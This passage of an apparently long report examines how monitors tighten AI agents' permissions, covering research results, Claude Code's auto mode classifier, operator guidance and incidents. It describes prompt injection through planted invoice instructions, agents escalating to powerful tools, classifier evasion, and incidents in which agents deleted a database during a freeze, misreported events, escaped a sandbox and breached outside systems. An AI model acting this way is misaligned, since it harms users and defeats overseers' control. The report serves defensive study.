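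| False labels on prompt injection cases | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

VEPA had the highest score each time, though random errors reduced its score by 0.05 and AGrail's by only 0.01. After updates, VEPA failed on 3.8% of the cases it had previously gotten right, compared with 6.6% to 12.7% for the other adaptive methods.

These scores cover only cases for which VEPA had an active rule, which by the end were 80% to 89% of cases on the separate benchmarks. The other methods were scored on the same cases, but VEPA had in effect selected those with a familiar pattern. When a language model handled the remaining cases, the combined system still scored highest on the whole set.

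Removing the verifier lowered the score by 0.13, while activating every verified rule immediately lowered it by 0.03. That comparison used correct labels, so it doesn't show how much the evidence requirement helps when some of the feedback is false. All the runs were recordings, so no agent could respond to a refusal by trying something else.

VEPA's guarantees cover only what happens after the language model has produced the record. If a false approval in an invoice's notes leads the model to record the upload as authorised, the rules may allow the upload every time. Missing information can also lead to a wrong approval. A rule that permits sending data to any recipient not on a list of outside organisations also permits sending it to an unknown recipient, unless the list includes the value "unknown".

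### Revoking only what a changed instruction affects

Sometimes permissions should change because the user has changed part of the request. Suppose a customer asks for refunds on two invoices and then decides to keep one of the orders. If the system leaves the original approval in place, the agent may pay both refunds. If it cancels the whole approval, the agent has to ask her again about the refund she still wants.

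Wang and colleagues store each approval in a graph, together with the facts it depends on and the values derived from them. In their example, a user has approved bookings for two passengers, A and B, then changes B's travel date. The system cancels B's flight choice and keeps A's booking unchanged. If B's new fare is $120 and the user had set a limit of $100, the agent asks only about B's limit. It can't ask the user to override a business rule. Each fact also has a version number, so the system can stop an action if a price or permission changes between approval and execution.

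The tests of the graph used 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, with simulated users and three models. The agents made at least one unsafe change in 75 of the 492 runs without the graph and in 8 with it. On the retail tasks, which most resemble the support agent's work, the number of runs with an unsafe change fell from 26 to 2, and the agents completed about as many tasks as they did without the graph. Two AI reviewers judged whether each change was safe, and a person settled their disagreements.

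On the airline tasks, the researchers also tried cancelling all approvals after every change and asking for everything that was missing. This led to 18 unsafe runs out of 150, compared with 6 for the full system. In a separate set of cases, with at most four questions allowed, the full system safely completed 91.7%, compared with 37.5% for a version that cancelled all approvals. The researchers designed those cases to contain the kind of partial change that the graph handles, so the second comparison is weak evidence of how often the graph would help in practice.

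A developer has to specify in advance what each action depends on, and a missing dependency would leave an outdated approval in force. A monitor could also use the recorded dependencies. If it found a planted instruction in invoice 3107, it could cancel only the actions that relied on that invoice.

### How agents respond to restriction

Most enforcement systems work outside the model. MiniScope, for example, arranges permissions in a hierarchy and limits the agent to those its task requires. Within such limits, the agent may still choose a more powerful tool than it needs.

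ToolPrivBench, the 544-scenario test cited earlier, measures whether agents choose more powerful tools than they need. Each scenario offers three standard tools and three that bypass safeguards or change more than necessary, and any of the six can complete the task. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager and can either use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database. The first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error, but a second call succeeds. In the tests, models chose the more powerful tools more often after such errors, and telling them to follow least privilege helped only a little once failures had accumulated.

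Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), three of whom had worked on elastic least privilege, tested whether agents would choose tools better if they could see how powerful each one was. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, they added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 8/10", and ran all the scenarios on eight models.

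With the labels, agents were less likely to use a powerful tool before trying all the standard ones. The share of scenarios in which they did so fell by up to 19.3 percentage points, which halved it. Irrelevant labels in the same format, showing response times, had no such effect. But on most models the labels alone mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool. The agent tried each standard tool once, received three errors and then used a powerful tool, although repeating any of the earlier calls would have worked.

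Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. The share of scenarios completed without a powerful tool rose for seven of the eight models. In the best case it rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, so even that agent used a powerful tool or failed to finish in almost half of the scenarios. The labels also have to be accurate. A language model drafted them for this study, and an independent rater agreed with 82% of the privilege classes it assigned.

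A monitor's refusal may look much like a tool failure to an agent. If so, removing an ordinary permission while leaving a more powerful one could make the agent more dangerous. Nobody has tested this directly, and the errors in ToolPrivBench were temporary faults, not refusals. The cautious approach is to remove the more powerful permissions first. Giving a reason for each refusal should also help, as it did with ActPlane.

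### A tightening that blocks a refund

Suppose the company has now connected a monitor to the support agent, and the agent follows a planted instruction to collect invoices. At 10:24 the monitor recognises the spreadsheet service and blocks the upload. At 10:25 it removes the single permission the agent uses for all outside web requests, including those to the company's payment provider.

| Time | The agent's next call | If the monitor had only blocked the upload | After it removes the permission |
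|---|---|---|---|
| 10:27 | Upload the invoices to a service the monitor doesn't recognise | Accepted | Refused |
| 10:33 | Refund 60 euros on invoice 4410 to customer 91 | Paid | Refused |

The tightening stops a breach that blocking alone would have missed. It also blocks a refund that the declared policy allows, on an invoice belonging to one of the agent's own customers. If R is the set of outside requests, the agent's permissions are now

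G′ = G − R

and R contained both the upload, which is outside D, and the refund, which is inside it.

A narrower change would remove permission for all outside requests except those to the payment provider. The monitor could have found this change by testing its original proposal against the harmless part of the morning's trace, much as ActGov tests its rules. The test would have shown the 45-euro refund at 10:04 failing. On a morning without refunds, the same test would have found no problem, which is again the difficulty with rarely used permissions.

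Neither change is complete, because the agent can still email the invoices out. If it also has a tool that edits customers' balances directly, it might use that instead when its refund is refused.

### Rollback, log-only trials, leases and approval

A company could limit the damage from a wrong adjustment in several ways. None of these experiments compares those methods on working agents, but the example of the support agent's morning shows how they differ.

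| Remedy | Upload at 10:27 | Refund at 10:33 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the permission, and roll back after a complaint | Refused | Refused, then paid after the rollback |
| Try the removal in log-only mode | Accepted | Paid |
| Remove the permission, and lend access to the payment provider | Refused | Paid after an automatic check |
| Hold both calls until a person decides | Refused | Paid when the person answers |

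Rollback restores the earlier permissions when someone reports a problem. It is simple and works well if the monitor has removed a harmless permission. Here it would also reopen the route for uploads, perhaps while the agent's memory still contains the planted instruction. Rolling back a removal loosens the agent's permissions, so it would need approval under Progent's rule. It shouldn't happen just because the agent reports a failed call, since a hijacked agent could report that too.

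Noyan's design includes a log-only mode, in which the monitor records which calls a permission change would have blocked but lets every call through. This mode is a poor response to a breach, because the 212 invoices would leave the company during the trial. It is much better suited to removing permissions that seem unused, because waiting a month does little harm. But a trial can miss a rarely needed permission, just as a usage record can.

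With leases, as under elastic least privilege, the agent would get temporary access to the payment provider only when it had a refund to pay. This works only if the company can grant access to the provider alone. If it can grant only general permission for outside requests, a five-minute lease is long enough for the agent to upload every invoice.

A person could easily tell the upload from the refund if the request showed the destination and the data. But if a fifth of tasks need an extra permission, there will be too many requests to review properly. Human approval is most useful for the few decisions that software can't make, such as whether to restore the agent's general access.

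In this morning's case, the company would do best to combine these approaches. The monitor should immediately block the upload and suspend outside requests, and the company should give the agent short-term access to the payment provider so that customer 91 receives her 60 euros. A person should then find out where the instruction came from before restoring anything else. Meanwhile, the company could run a log-only trial on permissions unrelated to the breach.

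## What operators of deployed systems report

Companies adjusted permissions based on usage records long before they had AI agents. Cloud providers look for unused access and recommend removing it, while Linux administrators use records of refused requests to decide what else a program may do. Operators have published far more about how many permissions go unused than about what breaks when someone removes them.

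### Unused access in the cloud

Google Cloud's recommender compares the permissions that a person's or program's account holds with the ones it has used. According to Google Cloud's *Policy Intelligence*, the recommender suggests revoking a role if nobody has used its permissions for 90 days, or replacing it with a narrower one if only some of them have gone unused. It also considers what similar users in the organisation do, which should help with rare needs because a colleague may have already used a permission that one employee hasn't needed yet.

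According to Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*, the recommender can look back at most 90 days. Suppose the support agent prepares a summary on the first day of each quarter. Any permissions it uses only for that job would look unused on 30 September, 91 days after the 1 July summary. A permission needed once a year would look unused for about nine months of the year.

The recommender covers only Google's main system of roles, not access lists on individual resources or the separate roles in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. An account that loses a role could therefore keep the same access through one of those lists.

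Revoking a role only narrows what an account can do, so under Progent's rule it could happen without approval. Google still leaves it to an administrator to review and apply the recommendations. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* favours more automation, advising companies to narrow the permissions of over-permissioned accounts automatically and to grant high-risk permissions only on demand and after approval. But the report gives no figures for how often a removal breaks something or how many recommendations customers accept, so it can't show whether automatic removal is safe in practice.

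### Rules generated from refusals

SELinux, a security system in the Linux kernel, works in the opposite direction. It gives every process and file a label and refuses any access that no rule allows. Each refusal goes into a log with the two labels and the operation. A program called audit2allow then turns log entries into new rules. If a web server has tried to read a file in someone's home directory, the result might be:

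```
allow httpd_t user_home_t:file read;
```

This rule, created after a request for one file was refused, lets any process with the web server's label read any file with the home-directory label, which covers thousands of files.

An administrator can also test a policy by running SELinux in permissive mode, which logs every access the policy would deny but lets the program continue, instead of stopping it at the first denial.

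The log doesn't show whether the program should have made the request. If an attacker had taken over the web server, the new rules would permit whatever the attacker had tried to do. If someone had saved a web page in the wrong directory, the right response would be to move the file. An administrator therefore has to read the generated rules before installing them. The same procedure would turn the support agent's blocked upload of 212 invoices into a permanent permission to upload invoices.

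### Where two widely cited figures come from

Parkinson and colleagues argue that organisations rarely achieve least privilege, citing findings that cloud accounts use only 1% of their permissions and that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had too many permissions. The original studies measured quite different things, and neither shows how many permissions a company could safely remove.

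Microsoft's 2023 report, which draws on more than 500 risk assessments and promotes a Microsoft product for managing permissions, found that accounts used 1% of the permissions they had been granted. Over 60% of the accounts had used none of their permissions in 90 days. If the 1% is an average across all accounts, the active ones used about 2.5% of theirs.

Over half of the accounts were "super admins", which can do everything. The main cloud platforms offer more than 40,000 permissions, so an administrator who used 400 of them, a lot for one job, would still use only 1%. The 1% figure is good evidence that companies grant complete sets of permissions instead of selecting individual ones. It doesn't show that the other 99% would never be needed, and organisations that request a risk assessment may not be typical.

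Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* puts the share at 2%, based on 209 million accounts. This isn't necessarily an improvement, because the 2024 report seems to count how many of 51,000 permissions were used at all, while the earlier report describes how much each account used.

*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 GitHub workflows collected up to July 2021. A workflow is a file of instructions that GitHub runs automatically, for example to test new code. At the time, every workflow could change the project's code unless its developer set a field called `permissions`. Only about 900 of the workflows used the field, and the paper counted all the others as over-privileged.

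The 99.8% is therefore the share of workflows that kept GitHub's default. Koishybayev and colleagues didn't check which workflows needed to change code, though they argue that hardly any should. They also found projects by looking for activity from GitHub's automation account, so their sample over-represents workflows that interact with the project, some of which presumably did need write access. Even so, the result shows how much a default matters, since almost nobody narrowed their permissions when doing so took extra work.

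Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025), in *Granite*, came closer to measuring which permissions are needed. They examined 12,916 jobs (parts of workflows) from some of GitHub's most popular projects and classed 46.6% as over-privileged. The earlier study used a different sample and definition, so the two percentages don't show a trend.

GitHub now has a monitor that records which permissions a job uses and proposes them to the developer. Moazen and colleagues show that its proposals can still be too broad because GitHub grants permissions to the whole job. In one job, a step that lists changed files needs only to read proposed changes, but the next step posts comments on them and needs to write. Both steps can therefore write, and the first could approve a malicious change. Their system, Granite, enforces separate permissions for each step. It blocked the ten attacks they built to test it and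 added an average of 3.67 seconds, or 55%, to each job.

### Approval prompts in Claude Code

Reviewing a cloud account's permissions every few months may be enough, but a coding agent can need a permission decision every few seconds. Claude Code was designed to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August.

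Many users avoid the prompts. In June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with an automatic check:

1. Reading and searching files goes ahead without a check. So does editing files inside the project, because the developer can review and undo those changes.
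2. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier. This was Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the system in March. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the same model reasons about the action at more length and makes the final decision.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

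The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. A false approval hidden in an invoice would therefore never reach it. But the classifier also can't check the agent's actions against those results. If the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that number in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. A separate program scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

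Auto mode mostly blocks individual calls rather than changing the agent's permissions. But it does suspend any user rules broad enough to let commands skip the classifier, such as one that allows all Python programs. It restores them when the user leaves auto mode.

The classifier's policy is partly written in ordinary language, in which a company can describe which services it trusts, what to block and what to allow as an exception. Much of what developers want to prohibit is hard to express in any other way. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) looked at security rules in CLAUDE.md, the file in which developers leave instructions for Claude Code. It estimates that Claude Code's built-in controls cover 16.6% of these rules and considers even that figure too high. For example, no permission pattern can enforce "never commit secrets", because patterns don't inspect a file's contents.

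Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions.

| Test | Quick answer alone | Full check |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff: harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The longer check removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through roughly three times as many dangerous actions. The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary use because it comes from actions Claude Code actually tried to take. It is also the least certain, because with only 52 cases the true rate could be about 9% to 30%.

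In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A yes to the support agent's email at 10:05 raised the same problem. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

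In the earlier example of a million actions with 100 deviations, these error rates would give 83 correct blocks and about 4,000 wrong ones. This is tolerable in auto mode because a wrongly blocked agent usually keeps its permissions and only has to try once more.

A low error rate per call can produce a much higher error rate per run. If each harmless call has about a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, and errors are independent, a run of 25 harmless calls has almost a 10% chance of at least one wrong block. At Gusto, a payroll software company that uses Anthropic's auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block, though Anthropic doesn't say how many of those blocks were correct.

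### Can people spot a dangerous request?

An approval rate of 93% or 97% doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless, because if 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of requests. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, someone has to plant a request that the reviewers should refuse.

Anthropic tested whether people reviewing approval requests would refuse a dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). They refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

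In this experiment, auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Adding human review as a second check would therefore have raised the number of commands stopped only slightly, from 937 to 943.

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, ran the study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, and developers might be more careful with their own company's database. The study also didn't measure how often testers refused harmless commands. But the testers' rate was 13.6% and the classifier's was 89%, so developers would have to be several times as attentive as the testers to match the classifier.

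Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so those in auto mode may have been doing less dangerous work. The comparison also relies on a language model's grading of the harm.

In a test by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. This is weak evidence of auto mode's effect, because attacks on Claude models without it succeeded only 0.09% of the time. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, had more success with attacks designed to get past the classifier. After Anthropic made improvements, auto mode still missed 7% of these attacks.

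These results are a good reason not to rely on people to approve a constant stream of small requests, but they don't show that people are bad at making fewer, larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests, though some of the rejected plans will have been rejected for taste and not safety. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. A company that relies on human approval could occasionally plant a dangerous request, as Anthropic did, to see what its reviewers catch.

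Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions started by a script still begin in manual mode.

### Permissions that can only shrink

Auto mode judges each action but leaves the agent's permissions almost unchanged. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* describes a design from the network company Cloudflare that instead removes permissions automatically during a task. Each task begins with a set list of permissions. When the agent accesses protected data, a component called the Trust Ratchet shortens the list, which can't grow again until a new task begins.

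In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment company's report with two ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. It starts with permission to fetch the report, read the ledgers, contact the payment company's support desk and post the summary.

When the report arrives, the harness holds it back from the model. The Trust Ratchet then removes access to the payment company and its support desk. Every enforcement point has to confirm the change before the harness releases the report, and if one doesn't respond, the report stays blocked.

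Someone has planted an instruction in one of the ledgers for the agent to attach the full account history to a support request. The agent tries, but it no longer has permission to do so. It can still post its summary, because the posting tool sends only a fixed set of figures to one channel.

This is close to Schneider's ban on sending after reading, except that a narrow tool remains available. Such a tool would also help the support agent. After the agent opened an invoice, the ratchet could remove general email and uploads but keep a tool that sends an invoice to the address the company has on file for that customer. Customer 88 would get her receipt at 10:05 if her private address was on file, and the upload at 10:24 would fail. The ceiling in elastic least privilege would have stopped both the receipt and the upload.

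No one, not even a manager, can restore a removed permission during the task. A separate process reviews past tasks and suggests changes to the permission lists for future tasks, and a policy owner decides whether to make them. It might suggest removing a permission that many successful tasks never used, or adding one whose absence keeps causing tasks to fail. Silverlock gives good reasons for not automating this decision. An attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency.

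The Agent Access Model is Cloudflare's proposal for building such a system, and Silverlock reports no measurements of how well it works. He acknowledges that a coarse policy will block legitimate work as well as attacks. He also considers agents that serve several people an unsolved problem. If Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, an agent that has read them for Alice might reveal them when answering Bob. Restricting the agent to what both may see would make it much less useful.

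Google's Beyond Zero also authorises each action separately. Silverlock says Google uses a reasoning engine for every decision, while Cloudflare tries to leave the agent with fewer permissions, so that there is less to decide. If Google's engine is a language model, it will presumably make the kinds of mistake that Anthropic measured. Silverlock suggests combining the two designs, so that mistakes can only affect permissions the agent still has.

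IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* describes Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, announced in September 2026, as combining monitoring, restricted workspaces and access enforcement. The description leaves unclear whether the platform changes an agent's permissions or only blocks its actions.

In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, head of security at Immuta, which sells data access controls, advises buyers to ask a vendor to demonstrate what happens when an authorised agent requests data it doesn't need for its task. Some systems will refuse the request, and others will only report it afterwards.

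### A month of baseline data

In September 2026, specialists from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, published guidance for companies that already run agents, summarised in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. They call default-deny at the tool call the most important pattern for agent security. This means blocking every tool call that no policy explicitly allows, which is how Cedar already works.

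The guidance also recommends suspending an agent automatically when it crosses a set threshold. The company would then cut off access in four places at once:

- revoke its credentials and end its sessions
- block its outgoing connections
- disable its tools and preserve its current state
- restrict its access to data and increase logging

This is much more severe than a blocked call in auto mode, so a false alarm would do far more harm. The guidance leaves high-impact actions to a person, regardless of the system's confidence level.

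Setting the threshold requires knowing what is normal for the agent. Under the guidance, companies should start with their highest-risk agents and collect at least 30 days of data before tuning their detection rules. Help Net Security points out that those agents keep running in the meantime, so the riskiest agents have the least reliable monitoring for the first month.

A thirty-day period also has only about a one-in-three chance of including a quarterly task, so the support agent's first quarterly summary might trigger a suspension.

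Default-deny helps because it needs no baseline and works from the first day. A company could also give its riskiest agents only read access for the first month, or require approval for anything they can't undo. That would make the month safer, but the baseline would be less useful because it wouldn't show how the agents normally use their full permissions. The added safety seems worth that loss for an agent that can move money.

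AWS has a commercial interest in this guidance, and one of the main authors, Gee Rittenhouse, oversees several AWS security products. But operators can follow the advice to put default-deny first without buying those products, because the two policy engines the guidance names, Cedar and Open Policy Agent, are open source.

These systems and proposals differ in how much they change without asking anyone.

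| System or proposal | Happens automatically | Waits for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud's recommender | Finding unused access | Removing it |
| GitHub's monitor | Proposing permissions for a job | Changing the workflow |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Blocking calls and suspending very broad user rules | Continuing after repeated blocks |
| Cloudflare's Agent Access Model | Removing permissions for the rest of the task | Changing the permissions for future tasks |
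| SANS and AWS guidance | Suspending the agent and revoking its credentials | Approving high-impact actions |

In all five, a person decides on lasting changes to an agent's or account's permissions, except perhaps in the SANS and AWS guidance, whose summary doesn't cover how a suspended agent regains access.

### Two officials on keeping a person involved

At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, US officials disagreed about human oversight of AI agents. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a person must always be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, who leads security work at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep someone involved at every step because of staff cuts and limited contract support. He favored having agents do the work and report back, with minimal permissions and continuous monitoring.

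Phogat and Rojas were speaking on a panel, not announcing policy. Their positions may also be closer than they sound, because being "in the loop" could mean approving every action or only setting goals and reviewing results. If Phogat meant approving every action, Anthropic's experiment suggests that the people doing so would soon catch few problems. Rojas's monitoring won't prevent irreversible actions if it only reports problems afterwards.

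Some companies involve people before an agent starts work. Immuta reviews the agents its employees build before anyone can publish them. Ben Beath, chief AI officer at the consultancy Avanade, told IT Brew that no agent should go live there without a named person to contact if it breaks. Neither rule requires anyone to approve individual actions, so the work doesn't increase as agents act more often.

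### How many organisations monitor their agents

There seems to be no independent survey of how many organisations compare their agents' actions with a written policy. The closest figures come from the consultancy McKinsey, which reported that 80% of organisations have adopted AI and 10% have AI governance. Help Net Security repeats these figures without giving a sample size or defining governance.

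Even with a sample size, the 10% figure wouldn't show how many organisations check their agents against policy. An organisation might have an AI committee and a written policy without ever checking an agent's log, or it might run a policy engine on every call without calling that governance. A useful survey would ask which of an organisation's agents pass through an enforcement point, who reviews the deviations, and whether the system may change permissions by itself.

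## Incidents in which agents exceeded their written limits

Without a survey, much of the public evidence about failures comes from incidents. This section discusses four from 2025 and 2026, though the public accounts vary in detail. For each one, it helps to know the written limit, what the agent's credentials or network allowed, what the records contained, how long it took someone to notice, and what changed afterwards. Apart from one replay by OpenAI, no one seems to have rerun these incidents with new safeguards, so the judgements below about whether automatically tightening permissions would have worked in time are inferences.

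### A code freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneur community SaaStr, was building a web app with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may alter the system. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database during the freeze.

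The freeze changed the declared policy but not the granted permissions. The agent had been working with the app's database, which was hosted on Replit, for nine days and could still delete it.

Lemkin discovered the loss himself when he came back to the project, which his posts suggest was within a day. He then asked the agent what had happened, but its answers were a poor record of events. The Stack points out that Lemkin seemed to believe the agent's claim that the deletion couldn't be undone, although Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes. Replit did recover the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Even before the deletion, the agent had written an apology at Lemkin's request that he considered partly untrue, as Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* recounts. Because an agent's own statements can be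 unreliable, Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write the records.

Replit's chief executive apologised. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, a weaker source than the others, lists the fixes as database separation and safer rollback. If separation means that the agent now works on a development copy, the agent has permanently lost the dangerous permission, and nobody has to remember to revoke it before a freeze.

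A monitor could have tightened the agent's permissions at either of two points before the deletion. It could have removed write access to the live database as soon as Lemkin declared the freeze. This would hardly have inconvenienced him, because he didn't want any changes. It could also have responded to the agent's earlier behaviour. In a post quoted by Geeks Around Globe, Lemkin complained that Replit had been "constantly ignoring code freezes" before the deletion. Removing write access after the first of these breaches would probably have saved the database.

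### A result that should have stayed in Slack

Replit's agent faced only a written rule, but a model at OpenAI also faced a technical barrier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was designed to work alone for very long periods and which the company was testing internally. One of its tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. It instead followed the contest's instructions to submit results on GitHub and opened a public pull request.

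The agent had therefore read two conflicting written instructions. OpenAI's should have taken priority, but a monitor that only searched the agent's working text for a statement of permission would have found one. A monitor needs a rule for whose instructions count as the declared policy.

The model was running in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to block access to outside services, and it did not have permission to post on GitHub. It found a weakness in the sandbox after about an hour. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task.

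OpenAI says it "quickly closed" the pull request but doesn't say how soon anyone noticed. By then other contestants had read it, and six later record submissions cite it. Closing the request couldn't undo the disclosure, though in this case the disclosed information was only a method for training models faster.

After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can automatically pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue.

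OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no numbers, and the model may not have repeated its earlier behaviour in the replay. Some of the missed actions seem worse than low severity. In one case, the model tried and failed to connect to other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine. The command happened to time out, but the monitor still failed by missing it.

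OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. This finding covers only what OpenAI had observed in this one deployment. Earlier in July, other OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was unaware of the attack as it happened.

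A monitor that reads each step as it happens could plausibly have prevented the pull request by acting automatically, since it would have had an hour to do so. But it would have had to suspend the agent, because tightening permissions doesn't help when the system that enforces them is faulty. The sandbox was already supposed to deny the agent network access, so removing that permission would have achieved nothing.

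### Eighty-three days before Australia was told

The Medicare breach took much longer to come to light. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) dates the access to 18 June, when it was already early morning on 19 June in Canberra.

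It is unclear exactly which written rule the agent broke. OpenAI's statement, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), describes "actions we did not intend", which isn't the same as actions a policy prohibited. The portal's owner had certainly not made the files public. The agent had internet access and used no private account or password, so there was no credential to revoke. It also lacked the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

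OpenAI told the Australian authorities that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records or deleted anything. It based these findings on its records of the run, which nobody had compared with any policy until a review after the Hugging Face attack.

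The documents allow an unusually exact account of the delay.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
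| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office is informed | 92 |

OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 of the 83 days but did not report it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The email reporting the breach then went to an address for tip-offs from the public and was not read for almost 36 hours. A better monitor would have shortened the first 54 days but not the reporting delay that followed.

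The portal's owner did not notice the breach on its own. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also look at why government systems had failed to detect it.

OpenAI says it will now notify affected organisations even when it has only partial information. It is re-examining agent tests back to November 2025. Kwon also told the inquiry that the company monitors models in real time during training tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said this had allowed OpenAI to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is much sooner than the earlier 83 days, but the alarm did not prevent the breach.

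In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports plans for a safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents "rapidly". The government hasn't released the full review, so outsiders can't check its findings on the failure to detect the breach.

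Tightening permissions automatically could have stopped the agent in time here, but only if the system had responded to an early warning. Before turning to the Medicare portal, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. A real-time monitor could have treated that attempt as a deviation and suspended the agent. A milder response would have been hard to choose, because blocking only the institute's site would have left the Medicare portal open, and removing all web access would have ended the research, though that would have been a minor loss in a test run.

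This assumes that the monitor could distinguish an attempt to obtain restricted data from an ordinary failed request. Research agents constantly run into missing pages and login screens, and an agent suspended each time would finish very little.

### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, with the earliest breach in April. Less is publicly known about these breaches than about the Medicare case. The earliest became public at least about three months after it happened, but the disclosure date doesn't show when Anthropic first noticed it.

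A configuration error led to a similar breach involving an OpenAI model (OpenAI, quoted in Willison, 2026). Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, was running exercises in which a model attacks a fictional target. The exercises were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but the error left them connected. One target's name happened to match a real web address, and the model attacked the real site as if it were part of the exercise.

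The written instructions in that incident limited the attack to the exercise, but the network did not enforce that limit. The agent's trace may have looked entirely correct, because the agent was attacking the target it had been given. A monitor that compared the trace with the written task would have found a match, so nothing would have triggered an automatic tightening of the agent's permissions. The same applies to Anthropic's three breaches if they arose in the same way.

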